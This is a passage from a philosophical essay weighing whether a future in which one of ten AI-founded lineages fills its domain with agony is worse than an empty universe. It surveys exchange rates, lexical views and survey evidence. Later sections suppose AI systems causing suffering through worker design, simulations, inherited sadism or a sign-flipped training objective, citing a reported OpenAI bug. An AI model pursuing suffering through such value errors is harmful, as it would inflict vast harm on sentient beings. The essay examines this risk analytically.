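All these calculations treat k as an exact number, but few people could defend a k of 8 against a k of 10. Thornley argues in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* that the vagueness is in the values themselves, and would remain even if we knew everything about our preferences. His example is a child who has to eat five Brussels sprouts to get some jelly. The child knows exactly how both taste, yet the trade may be neither worth it nor not worth it. Removing one sprout might still not settle the matter. By contrast, if the original trade had been exactly neutral, any improvement would have made it worthwhile.

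On the simplest version of Thornley's view, a population's value is

w × (total happiness) − (1 − w) × (total suffering),

where w is the weight on happiness. Several values of w are acceptable, and one population is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every one of them. If neither population passes this test against the other, they are *incommensurable*, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good.

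Thornley illustrates the view with weights from 0.4 to 0.6, which correspond to an m between two-thirds and one and a half. If a unit of resources yields as much suffering as happiness, the ten-lineage world has a weighted score between 3 and 5, so it is better than an empty universe on every weighting. But if a unit yields nine times as much suffering as happiness, k ranges from 6 to 13.5, and the total 9 − k ranges from 3 down to −4.5. The ten-lineage world is then neither better nor worse than an empty universe. Making the nine good domains 10% happier would not change this, because the total would still range from 3.9 to −3.6.

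The suffering in the tenth domain still matters. A world with nine flourishing domains and an empty tenth scores higher on every weighting than the same world with agony in the tenth. So people can be certain that the tenth lineage has made things worse even if there is no fact about whether the world as a whole is worth having.

Imprecision also blocks one form of the Very Repugnant Conclusion. A life can be barely worth living because it contains a great deal of joy and almost as much pain. On the more pessimistic weightings such a life counts as bad, so adding more of them can't make a world containing torment better than an excellent one. But lives with a tiny pleasure and no pain count as good on every weighting, and since every acceptable rate is finite, enough of them still make up for any torment. Thornley concedes a related repugnant result for these nearly blank lives, but thinks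 we imagine them wrongly. We picture ourselves bored by endless potatoes and background music, and boredom is a kind of suffering. He suggests picturing dreamless sleep with a sweet's worth of pleasure at the end. That makes the lives in C seem less dreary, but it doesn't help the people in B.

### What surveys show about k

Philosophers' intuitions vary widely, and *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) tested other people's in nine experiments with 5,776 participants in all. In one, 474 Americans imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some read that each inhabitant was either always extremely happy, a feeling like falling in love, or always extremely unhappy, a feeling like torture. They then said what percentage of the inhabitants would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than not. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy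 people for each unhappy one. Other participants read that every inhabitant had both kinds of experience, and they said people would have to be happy about 75% of the time.

The similarity of the two answers is a little surprising, because a person who suffers for a quarter of her life enjoys the other three-quarters, while a person in permanent torment gets nothing from her neighbours' happiness. Many critics of the symmetric view think this difference is decisive, but the participants' average answers don't reflect it.

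A ratio of three to one might reflect either m or r, since torture is plausibly more intense than falling in love. Caviola and colleagues tried to isolate m, the moral part, in an experiment with 278 participants. They described mild happy and unhappy experiences of equal intensity, and explained that the people having them would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. Participants who accepted this still wanted about 62% of the population to be happy, which puts m at around 1.6. But the most common answer was 51%, which is what a symmetric view requires.

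If all the domains have the same population, 90% of people in the ten-lineage world are happy. That is more than the average participant required in any of these experiments, but for several reasons it may not follow that most people would think the world better than nothing.

The average percentage does not give the average exchange rate. If half the participants answer 51% and the other half 99.9%, the mean is about 75%, even though half have a k near 1 and half have a k of 999. According to Reinstein's summary, an anonymous reviewer for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, similarly objected that an average of different moral positions may not be a position anyone holds.

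The answers also follow the intensity of the experiences only loosely. In another experiment, Caviola and colleagues gave 356 participants a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. Participants wanted 62% of people to be happy when the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, and 82% when the happiness was mild and the suffering extreme. Taken literally, the first answer implies that a unit of suffering counts about 160 times as much as a unit of happiness, and the second implies that it counts less than a twentieth as much. Nobody plausibly holds both views. Participants more likely chose a comfortable majority and adjusted it somewhat for intensity.

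The wording of the question may also have pushed the answers up. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, found some of the survey's results apparently contradictory, and he offers an explanation in his comments in Reinstein's summary. The researchers asked when a world would be positive overall, but not when it would be negative. Someone might want 60% happy people before calling a world good and 60% unhappy people before calling it bad. Thornley's weights of 0.4 to 0.6 produce the same symmetric pattern, so asking the question both ways would help to distinguish a high k from an imprecise one.

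The contradiction Bruers had in mind comes from an experiment in which 157 participants considered adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. These scores are almost equally far from the midpoint of 4, so the extra weight on suffering disappeared.

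People give far harsher answers when asked whether they would act. Caviola and colleagues describe a 2001 pilot study by Rozin and Royzman, in which 14 people considered pressing a button that would cause one person a minute of intense pain and give others similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused when the pleasure was ten times as great. Asked how many people would have to enjoy a minute of pleasure before they would press it, all but one said no number would be enough. The Center for Reducing Suffering, in *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, cites another finding that people wanted about 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. At that ratio, k is 100 and the ten-lineage world scores −91.

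Some of that gap probably comes from a reluctance to cause harm rather than a belief about how bad the harm is. But founding a set of lineages is more like pressing the button than like judging a world that already exists, so the harsher answers may be the relevant ones for someone deciding whether to found them.

Reinstein looked for follow-up studies and found none. *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the survey's asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and finds a negative total for humanity. This is a large extrapolation, because people gave the ratio for imaginary lives of pure torment and pure love, and it may not hold for real people who rate their own lives as mediocre.

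Extending the ratio to a universe is an even larger step. The same percentage applies to a population of any size only if people's views don't depend on size. There is good evidence that people pay little attention to size, but that doesn't show their views are independent of it. Caviola and colleagues mention an experiment in which people offered about the same amount of money to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. A participant who accepts a world where a quarter of the 1,000 inhabitants live in torment has agreed to 250 victims. She may never have considered whether she would accept 10³⁰ victims for the sake of three times as many happy strangers, and her answer about the smaller world doesn't commit her either way.

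## Views on which some suffering cannot be outweighed

On a lexical view, no number of flourishing domains could make up for the tenth, whereas in the last section some number could, however large k was. The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words, by first letter and then, among words that share it, by second. A lexical view similarly ranks outcomes by their worst suffering first, and by anything else only when they tie on that.

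### Three forms of the view

The most convenient classification comes from a critic. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), sorts versions of negative utilitarianism by how much more they count suffering than happiness. His weak version, with an exchange rate between the two, is roughly the negative-leaning view of the last section. The other three go further:

- *Absolute*: only suffering counts.
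- *Lexical*: happiness counts too, but no amount of it outweighs any suffering, however slight.
- *Lexical threshold*: happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but beyond some point no amount of it is enough.

Here is how three worlds compare with an empty universe on each version.

| World | Absolute | Lexical | Lexical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten flourishing domains, no suffering at all | Equally good | Better | Better |
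| Ten flourishing domains, one pricked thumb | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Nine flourishing domains, one in agony | Worse | Worse | Worse |

Ord objects to absolute negative utilitarianism by imagining a utopia that is about to lose nearly all its joy. Its people will be left with muzak and potatoes but won't suffer, so an absolute negative utilitarian would be indifferent to the loss. Against the lexical version, he imagines that someone in this utopia pricks her thumb on a rose whose scent more than makes up for the pain. A lexical negative utilitarian would still reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes to prevent the prick. Both objections are strong, but they don't apply to views on which only suffering above some threshold cannot be outweighed.

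Ord's essay drew several replies. Knutsson (2016) complained that it makes strong claims without caveats or references to published work that challenges them. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”*, Magnus Vinding also objected to its account of Karl Popper. Ord treats Popper's remark that pleasure cannot outweigh pain as the main origin of negative utilitarianism. These objections are reasons not to rely on the essay as a neutral survey, but they don't affect the classification.

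Another reply defends the weak version, which Ord thinks is probably incoherent because happiness and suffering have no natural common unit. Benthamite, who posts short videos on ethics, proposes comparing the happiest brain that could be built from a fixed number of particles with the brain that would suffer most, built from the same number. This gives a common unit, but the exchange rate it yields is k as a whole rather than the moral weight m.

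### One domain of agony or two

On a threshold view, we can describe a world with two numbers: the amount of extreme suffering and the net value of everything else. The ten-lineage world is (1, 9) and an empty universe is (0, 0). The world with less extreme suffering is better, and the second number only breaks ties. The empty universe is therefore better than the ten-lineage world, and would remain better even if there were nine million flourishing domains instead of nine.

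However, some futures with extreme suffering are better than others. A future with two domains in agony and eight flourishing, (2, 8), is worse than (1, 9). A future with one domain in agony and nine empty, (1, 0), is also worse than (1, 9), because the two contain equal amounts of extreme suffering and (1, 9) contains more happiness. The worst-domain rule gave one domain of agony the same score as nine. Someone with a lexical view can think that the tenth lineage has spoiled the future and still have an overriding reason to stop a second lineage from doing the same.

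If a thousand lineages share the universe and one creates agony, there is a hundredth as much extreme suffering as in the ten-lineage world. She would think this much better, but still worse than nothing.

### Omelas and the torture bargain

People who find lexical views intuitive often point to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a cellar. Some citizens who learn about the child walk away and never return. Many readers sympathise with them, apparently because they think no amount of happiness could make up for the child's misery.

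Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, explains the reaction differently. Leaving does nothing for the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit in a wrong than as a judgment about which world is better. He no longer has the same reaction when he changes the story so that the child lives in a distant country and the city's joy doesn't depend on her misery, although rescuing her would destroy that joy. However, the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, discussing a similar case from William James, says that his own intuition survives when the victim is no longer a means to other people's happiness.

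Mogensen's altered story is much closer to the ten-lineage case than the original Omelas is, because the nine good lineages gain nothing from the suffering of the tenth domain's victims. Anyone whose confidence in a lexical view comes from Omelas should check whether they are still as confident when they consider the altered story.

Another argument comes from a 2025 online debate among utilitarians about whether happiness can always "offset" suffering. Defenders of the threshold say that a perfectly rational, self-interested being who will live through everybody's life would refuse seventy years of the worst possible torture, no matter how much bliss followed, and that morality should reflect her refusal. There is some evidence that real people would refuse even much less suffering. Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*,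 cites an informal survey of 99 people in which about 45% would not endure even one minute of intense suffering for any number of extra happy years.

Critics answered that 10¹⁰ years of bliss and 10¹⁰⁰ years feel about the same when we try to imagine them. If so, we can't infer from a refusal whether outweighing torture would take infinite bliss or just an enormous amount. This seems right, but it does little to help defend the ten-lineage world, since any k above 9 makes that world worse than nothing.

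### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

Mogensen doesn't rely on intuitions about torture bargains. He derives the threshold view from five assumptions that many people find plausible, although he doesn't claim that we should accept the result. One is separability, the principle behind the Egyptology objection. Two others also concern comparisons between populations in general:

- *Completeness*: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
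- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

Mogensen also assumes that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living. This contradicts the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a large enough population of these slightly bad lives would be worse than Tim Mulgan's example of ten billion people living long lives of unrelieved agony. Mogensen makes the assumption because many people find that conclusion very hard to believe.

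The last assumption is that enough bad lives can outweigh any number of excellent ones, even if each bad life is only slightly bad. Adding both groups to a world would then make it worse.

The proof has four steps.

1. By the contrary of the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, suppose that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones.
2. Now suppose that one tortured life is no worse than a million slightly bad ones. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives are then no worse than two million slightly bad ones, and so on up to ten billion tortured lives. This contradicts step 1, and it would do so with any other number in place of a million. So, given completeness, a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones.
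3. Add nine domains of excellent lives to the world, along with enough slightly bad lives to make the whole addition a change for the worse.
4. Replace all those slightly bad lives with one tortured life. By step 2 and separability, this makes the world worse still. By transitivity, adding nine flourishing domains and one tortured life is worse than adding nothing.

If the assumptions are true, the tenth lineage needs only one victim to make the ten-lineage world worse than an empty one.

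### What each opponent gives up

Symmetric total utilitarians accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, as does anyone with a fixed, finite exchange rate. They hold that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony. Mogensen notes that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, who wrote a standard book on population ethics, could not see why this conclusion is repugnant.

Average utilitarians reject separability and face the Egyptology objection. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued against transitivity, a position Mogensen says he can't take seriously.

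He finds it much more reasonable to give up completeness, as Thornley does, but this doesn't help much by itself. Without completeness, the argument no longer shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones, but steps 3 and 4 still work if we replace that life with ten billion tortured lives. Mogensen cites an estimate that the expected number of future people is 10²⁸. If the tenth domain held a tenth of that number, it would have 10¹⁷ times as many victims as the argument needs.

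Someone could also hold that ten billion tortured lives and a vast number of slightly bad ones are incommensurable. That would avoid both the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion and its contrary. If she keeps all of Mogensen's assumptions except completeness, she can avoid saying that the ten-lineage world is worse than an empty one, but she cannot say that it is better or equally good.

The most interesting option is to deny that enough slightly bad lives can always outweigh excellent ones. *Lexical total utilitarianism* gives each life two scores. One measures how well the life goes in deep matters such as autonomy and meaning, and the other measures trivial pleasures and pains. We add up each kind of score across everyone, and in the simplest version the trivial totals matter only if the deep totals tie. A slightly bad life scores zero on deep matters, so no number of such lives can outweigh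 one deeply good life, and step 3 fails.

But someone who avoids Mogensen's conclusion in this way still has to decide how bad agony is compared with the deep goods, which amounts to choosing an exchange rate, k. Suppose each of the nine flourishing domains has a deep score of 1. If the domain of agony scores −4, the ten-lineage world totals 5 and is better than an empty world. If it scores −20, the total is −11 and the world is worse than an empty one.

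The assumption she rejects also matters for the nine good domains. Mogensen points out that about ten thousand trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish are alive today. If such animals have slightly bad lives, and enough such lives can outweigh any number of excellent ones, today's world could be bad on balance even without torture. The same could be true of a domain with superb lives and vast numbers of simple, mildly unhappy worker minds.

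### Sequences of small steps

The best-known objection to a threshold is that we can get from agony to mild discomfort by steps too small to matter. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) starts with one person in water at 200 degrees. It would surely be worse for 100 people to be in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse still for 10,000 people to be in water at 199.98 degrees. Getting down to 100 degrees this way would take 10,000 steps and 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ people. If every step makes things worse, transitivity implies that enough people in mildly uncomfortable water is worse than one person being boiled.

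Ord uses a similar sequence and extends it to happiness. If each step makes suffering only finitely less bad, then a million people in agony are only finitely many times worse than one pinprick. Some amount of happiness, perhaps a happy year, outweighs the pinprick. So unless the value of happiness has a limit, enough of it outweighs the agony. A defender of the threshold has to say either that the value of happiness is limited or that, at some point in the sequence, a barely noticeable increase in suffering makes things infinitely worse.

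One response is to accept the sudden jump. Vinding argues that nearly everyone accepts one already, because even classical utilitarians think that a barely perceptible pain matters more than any number of neutral experiences. But that jump is much easier to justify than one between two almost identical agonies, because neutral experiences aren't bad at all.

Dale Dorsey suggests that the line falls where suffering interferes with a person's "global life projects". Schönherr (2017) rejects this proposal in *Still Lives for Headaches*. The proposal would also work badly in the tenth domain, since minds that exist only to suffer may have no life projects.

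A commenter on the Bentham's Bulldog essay argues from biology that a trillion dust specks never add up to agony, because a speck activates nerve fibres for touch while torture activates fibres for pain. But the fibres that carry the pain of torture also carry the pain of a stubbed toe. The argument therefore shows at most a break between touch and pain, and the threshold view requires one between pain and agony.

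Other defenders deny that the jump has to be sudden. In the 2025 debate, one proposed that the happiness needed to offset suffering rises without limit as the suffering approaches the threshold. Offsetting suffering just below the threshold might take 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, and offsetting suffering slightly closer to it might take 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This makes the threshold look less arbitrary, but in a series of fixed steps of a hundredth of a degree, one step still has to cross it. In response to examples like this, the defender said he had moved some way towards thinking he was wrong.

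Vinding also points to views on which extreme suffering is worse than any amount of mild suffering, even though no sharp line separates the two. The line might be vague, for example, like the line between a hill and a mountain. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that it can be vague whether something is infinitely bad.

A simpler response is to give extreme suffering an enormous but finite weight, so that offsetting an hour of the worst pain might take trillions of years of bliss. This view requires no infinite jump and leads to the same conclusion about the ten-lineage world. The small steps are therefore a serious problem for a strict threshold, but they don't show that the nine flourishing domains outweigh the tenth.

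### Gustafsson's counterexamples

In a draft paper, *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson compares two outcomes for the same people. In one, everyone enjoys a century of bliss and then feels a pinprick. In the other, one person is tortured for a century and everyone else lives for a century without pleasure or pain. With enough people, the pinpricks contain more total suffering than the torture, so a negative utilitarian who adds up suffering has to choose the torture.

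Vinding replies that someone who accepts a threshold can choose the bliss, because no number of pinpricks adds up to torture. He then uses a similar example to argue against the symmetric view. In one outcome, everyone has a neutral century followed by a tiny pain. In the other, one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else has fifty years of tiny pains, fifty years of equally intense tiny pleasures, and two more tiny pleasures at the end. With enough people, a classical utilitarian has to choose the outcome with the torture.

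Gustafsson anticipated a similar objection and answers that if we imagine the tiny pleasures as intense enough, we will see that they outweigh the tiny pains. Vinding says that this assumes what it is meant to prove and ignores the person being tortured. Vinding is right that the torture is the hardest part to accept. These examples make a threshold look better than either simple sum.

Gustafsson gives another example against threshold views that is harder to answer. In one outcome, everyone enjoys a century of bliss, and then one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone spends a century in pain just short of severe. Anyone who holds a threshold view has to choose the century of pain, however many people there are.

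Vinding suggests imagining a low threshold, at the point where discomfort becomes genuine pain. Everyone then has a century of mild discomfort, which sounds much less terrible. But a threshold that low would make almost any realistic future worse than an empty universe, and it raises a problem close to Ord's pricked thumb example. If the threshold is near torture, ten domains of near-torture are better than ten flourishing domains where one person briefly crosses the threshold.

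*Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, a reply to the 2025 defence of the threshold, poses a wider dilemma. If the threshold depends on intensity, someone who threatens to cause one instance of extreme suffering could get you to inflict slightly milder suffering on any number of people. If it depends on the total, then in a world just below the threshold, preventing someone from stepping on a Lego brick could matter more than bringing joy to billions.

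A threshold on the total also violates separability. Whether ice cream can make up for a poke with a paperclip might depend on whether somebody broke a leg ten thousand years ago. In the ten-lineage case, the badness of a small amount of suffering in the third domain would depend on how much suffering the tenth lineage had already produced.

In a comment on the essay, a defender of the threshold replied that suffering just below the line would feel extremely different from suffering above it. If so, the century of near-severe pain is much less bad than it sounds. But the sequence of small steps gives us reason to doubt that the two would feel so different.

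### A near-perfect paradise and a small hell

Suppose a paradise contains 10⁴⁰ superb lives and a thousand people in agony, while a small hell contains 999 people in equal agony and nobody else. On a lexical view, the hell is better because it has one fewer person in agony. Both worlds are populated, so defenders of the view can't answer this objection by saying that empty worlds are hard to imagine.

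In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding answers an objection of this kind under the title "Comparing repugnant conclusions". Comparison is fair here, since total utilitarians face the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which can favour a world with vastly more victims. Choosing the small hell at least reduces the number of victims, but only by one person in a thousand, and it gives up 10⁴⁰ superb lives. Someone with a finite k can choose the paradise in this case but still has to accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion in others.

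### The charge that an empty universe would be best

In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart argued that a consistent negative utilitarian would have to support destroying the world, since this would prevent all future suffering. According to Ord, Popper accepted that this would follow if minimizing suffering were the criterion of right action, but said he had meant it only as one of several rules of thumb for public policy.

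An absolute negative utilitarian thinks nothing can be better than an empty universe. Someone who thinks only suffering beyond some threshold cannot be outweighed can still think ten flourishing domains would be wonderful, as long as nobody in them suffers beyond that threshold. Mogensen adds that the threshold might be so extreme that we could reasonably doubt any life will ever reach it. That reply doesn't help with the ten-lineage world, which by stipulation contains a whole domain in agony, and it seems weak for any future with 10²⁸ people.

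His other reply, that an axiology doesn't tell us what we may do, is better. Someone can believe that an empty universe would be better than the ten-lineage world and also that killing is wrong, or that we have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on the value of outcomes. In the 2025 debate, defenders of the threshold added that nobody can end all sentience and prevent its return. They also argued that uncertainty about ethics and the value of cooperating with people who disagree are strong reasons not to try.

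Symmetric utilitarians must also sometimes prefer an empty universe. With a k of 1, a future with one flourishing domain and nine in agony scores −8, while an empty universe scores zero. Sometimes ranking emptiness first is therefore not a decisive objection to a view. The stronger objection to a threshold is that it ranks emptiness first even when nearly everyone flourishes. People who find that unacceptable have a good reason to reject the threshold. But the threshold shouldn't be treated as a licence for violence, because judging an outcome to be better is different from permitting people to bring it about.

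### Tiny chances of extreme suffering

A lexical view becomes much more demanding under uncertainty. If we always prefer the option with less expected extreme suffering, then even the smallest difference in the probability of such suffering decides our choice. A critic in the 2025 debate pointed out that before choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream, we would have to work out which was less likely to lead to torture somewhere, and we could consider taste only if the chances were exactly equal.

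Bentham's Bulldog develops a further argument, from the philosopher Michael Huemer, against any threshold of severity past which suffering cannot be outweighed by milder harms. Suppose you can either save everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe or take a one-in-R chance of preventing one person's torture, where R is a number far too large to write out. Preventing the stubbed toes seems clearly better. Now suppose the same choice comes up in R separate galaxies. If preventing the stubbed toes is better in each galaxy, and what happens in one doesn't affect the others, it should be better in all of them together. The R tiny chances would together prevent about one torture on average, so enough stubbed toes are worse than one torture, and there is no such threshold.

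The main defender of the threshold in the 2025 debate accepted that any reduction in the chance of extreme suffering comes first. Another option is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, so that a choice about ice cream no longer depends on a tiny risk of extreme suffering. But this can fail badly when many small risks add up. If a million lineages each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of filling a domain with agony, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. Someone who rounds each lineage's risk down to zero would miss a danger that is more likely than not. She has to apply the cut-off to the whole set of lineages, which requires an estimate of t.

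## How likely a suffering-producing lineage is, and how much suffering it could hold

No AI lineage has controlled a region of space, so we can't estimate t by counting past cases. The lack of direct evidence, which DiGiovanni lists among the reasons to think s-risks very improbable, is a weak reason because the technology such a lineage would need doesn't exist yet. We can only ask how a lineage might come to create vast suffering and how common the conditions for that would be.

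The total value also depends on how much suffering the tenth lineage's domain would hold. The examples so far have assumed that this lineage uses all its resources to produce agony as efficiently as possible. Let q be the share of its resources that it uses to run minds that suffer, and let e be the suffering produced per unit of those resources, as a fraction of the maximum possible. If the rest of the domain is neither good nor bad, the domain subtracts k × q × e from the total. With q at 10% and e at 1%, that is k/1,000, so k would have to exceed 9,000 for the ten-lineage world to be worse than an empty one.

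Such a domain could still contain an s-risk. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them were in agony, that star would hold more than a million victims for every person alive today. A lineage is therefore much more likely to create an astronomical amount of suffering than to fill its domain with agony, and a figure for t means little until we know which of the two it describes. Sotala and Gloor use the loose definition of an s-risk, which depends only on absolute scale. This may be partly why they think s-risks are about as probable as human extinction, while DiGiovanni thinks the worst ones are much less likely.

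### The argument that almost nobody aims at suffering

The main reason to expect a low t is that people who shape the future want it to go well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilisation able to settle space could probably also make its inhabitants' lives worth living. People have both selfish and altruistic reasons to want that, and hardly anyone wants a bad outcome for its own sake. Vast happiness and vast suffering are both very unusual ways to use a galaxy, but happiness is the only one of the two that many people work towards.

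Sotala and Gloor report Ben West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy", so cruel practices need not come from a wish to cause suffering. Factory farms exist because they produce meat cheaply, and nobody runs one in order to hurt chickens. If growing meat from cells became cheaper, people would close the farms out of the same laziness.

But laziness has done great harm in the meantime. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that 68 billion animals were slaughtered for food in 2012 and that close to 12 million Africans were shipped into slavery. Better technology made both possible on that scale. Some people also want others to suffer, for entertainment, as in the Roman arena, or as punishment. So West's argument is a good reason to think that few lineages would devote a whole domain to agony, but a much weaker reason to think that few would tolerate agony somewhere in it.

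### Suffering as a by-product

A lineage with large projects needs workers, and some of them may be able to suffer. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain evolved in a wide variety of animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to make a creature avoid certain things. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, might build pain into its worker robots for the same reason. Humans evolved empathy because they had to get along with one another, which a system that rules its domain alone doesn't need to do.

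The workers might not get much happiness in return. According to one psychological hypothesis, negative emotions prompt specific reactions, such as running away, while positive emotions encourage people to play and explore, which builds skills and friendships. A lineage that wants obedient workers has a use for specific reactions, but it may not want its workers to develop skills and friendships of their own.

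Whether it could get the same work without the pain is a difficult question. Suppose a robot collects 10, 11 or 13 pieces of litter a day, equally often, and its designer wants it to feel better the more it collects. Suppose too that feelings, good or bad, use resources in proportion to their strength. The designer could give it 0, 1 or 3 units of pleasure, which would use 4 units of resources over three days, one of each kind. Or she could give it one unit of pain for 10 pieces, nothing for 11 and two units of pleasure for 13. The differences between good and bad days would be the same, but the robot's feelings would use only 3 units of resources. In this example, sparing the robot all pain takes a third more resources.

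That might be a tiny part of the cost of running the robot. A lineage willing to give up 1% of its output to spare its workers would then do so, but it would use workers that suffer if painless ones were 5% less productive. So t depends on how much output the lineage would give up to prevent suffering and how much it would have to give up, and nobody knows either. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* leaves open whether minds could run entirely on "gradients of bliss", where a bad day is just a less pleasant one. It also says that our robot descendants probably wouldn't bother to build such minds even if it were possible.

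A lineage might also cause suffering through research. It might simulate the evolution of life to learn what other civilisations it could meet, or simulate people to study their psychology. If the simulations are detailed enough, the minds inside them may be conscious. DiGiovanni adds that removing the suffering could make a simulation less accurate, so even a researcher who disliked the suffering would have a reason to leave it in.

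A lineage could cause this suffering even if it cared about some of what we value. Its makers may have taught it to care only about humans or very human-like minds. It might also cause suffering because it is in a hurry. Sotala and Gloor mention an estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. A lineage that wanted to maximise happiness and took this estimate literally might send out robots that suffer rather than wait for a design that suffers less.

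The same capabilities could prevent all of this suffering. A superintelligence with modest concern for its workers would be far better able than we are to find out which processes suffer and design systems without them. Sotala and Gloor also propose a fallback goal, a simpler aim that takes over if a system's main goal fails certain safety tests. The fallback goal wouldn't produce a utopia, but avoiding a terrible future seems much easier than specifying an excellent one.

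### Suffering that someone intends

Deliberate suffering needs a rarer motive, but a lineage with that motive would be trying to raise q and e.

A lineage might inherit a motive to cause suffering from the people who control it. DiGiovanni notes that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation. People with these traits may be unusually keen to gain power and unusually good at it, so cruelty could be more common among those who found lineages than among people in general. Retribution is a more ordinary motive. Many people think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence requires, and a lineage that held this view could punish its offenders for millions of years.

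It might also get the motive by accident. Most goals that an AI system could end up with by mistake have nothing to do with suffering. But a system that its makers have almost taught to care about suffering has a detailed idea of what suffering is, and a small error could make it pursue suffering instead of avoiding it. DiGiovanni describes a harmless case at OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, and a bug made it produce as much of that text as it could. Progress in making AI systems share their designers' values could therefore raise t for a while before lowering it. A complete reversal is probably one of the easier errors to notice, though, because the system does the opposite of what its makers want. Sotala and Gloor report a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky to avoid the problem by never giving a system a complete description of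 human values, since a small change could turn such a description into a description of hell.

A lineage might also create suffering as a threat against others who care about it, but that depends on dealings between lineages.

In Sotala and Gloor's most relevant scenario for a diverse future, the first superintelligence gives every living person a planet or a galaxy and makes no rules about what happens there. They think some owners would almost certainly use theirs for widespread cruelty. Suppose eight billion people each get a galaxy and one in ten million of them is a committed torturer. Then t is only 0.00001%, but 800 galaxies fill with agony. Someone with a lexical view would find this appalling. On a linear view, k would have to be almost ten million before the whole was worse than nothing.

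### Suffering that nobody designs

A domain may contain suffering that its lineage didn't cause, since other planets may have animals that starve, fall ill and eat one another. DiGiovanni suggests that a lineage could leave them alone because it doesn't care, has other priorities, or fears making things worse. It might also spread wildlife to lifeless planets because it values nature.

Whether this would be bad on balance depends partly on whether evolution produces more suffering than enjoyment. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that it does. Most wild animals have far more offspring than can survive, so the typical animal dies soon after birth, often horribly. Ng also offered a proof, which writers on wild animals cited for over two decades.

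Suppose n animals fail to reproduce for each one that succeeds. The successful animal enjoys itself and the others suffer. Feelings motivate animals, but they also use up resources. Let F(C) be the strength of a feeling that costs C, with the same function for enjoyment and suffering, and let each extra unit of cost add less than the one before. In Ng's model, natural selection makes the contrast between success and failure as strong as it can within a fixed budget:

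maximise F(C_E) + F(C_S), subject to C_E + n × C_S = budget,

where C_E is what the successful animal spends on enjoyment and C_S is what each failing animal spends on suffering. Since n animals pay for suffering and only one pays for enjoyment, suffering is an expensive way to create contrast. At the best split, F′(C_S) = n × F′(C_E), where F′ is how much strength one more unit of cost would add. If n is above 1, each failing animal therefore suffers less intensely than the successful one enjoys itself.

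The step that failed is the one from this result to the totals. Total suffering is n × F(C_S), and it exceeds the enjoyment F(C_E) exactly when

F′(C_S) × F(C_S) > F′(C_E) × F(C_E).

Diminishing returns guarantee that F′ is larger on the left. But F is smaller there because each failing animal's feelings are weaker, so the product of F and F′ can be larger on either side. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, Groff and Ng (2019) corrected the error and concluded that the model doesn't determine whether suffering or enjoyment predominates.

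They illustrate the corrected model with the logarithmic curve F(C) = ln(C + 1), assuming that nine animals fail for each one that succeeds. If the budget averages 1 per animal, the successful one gets 2.3 units of enjoyment and the nine failures suffer about 0.95 units between them. If it averages 9, enjoyment rises to 3.9 units and total suffering to 15.4. This fits Groff and Ng's suggestion that the balance may lean further towards suffering in species with more intense experiences.

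The correction doesn't show that wild animals are happy. Groff (2019), in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, warns that both versions of the model are probably deeply flawed, because ecosystems change and evolution depends on its own history. One of his readers suggested that animals with a greater capacity for suffering might survive better in harsh places. If so, suffering would tend to be more severe where it is more frequent.

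For the ten-lineage case, scale matters more than the sign. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, and animals use a tiny fraction of that. A lineage could therefore leave every wild animal in its domain alone, permitting an astronomical amount of suffering, and still have almost all of its resources for other uses. Simulated wildlife could take up a much larger share of those resources.

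### Whether agony and bliss cost the same energy

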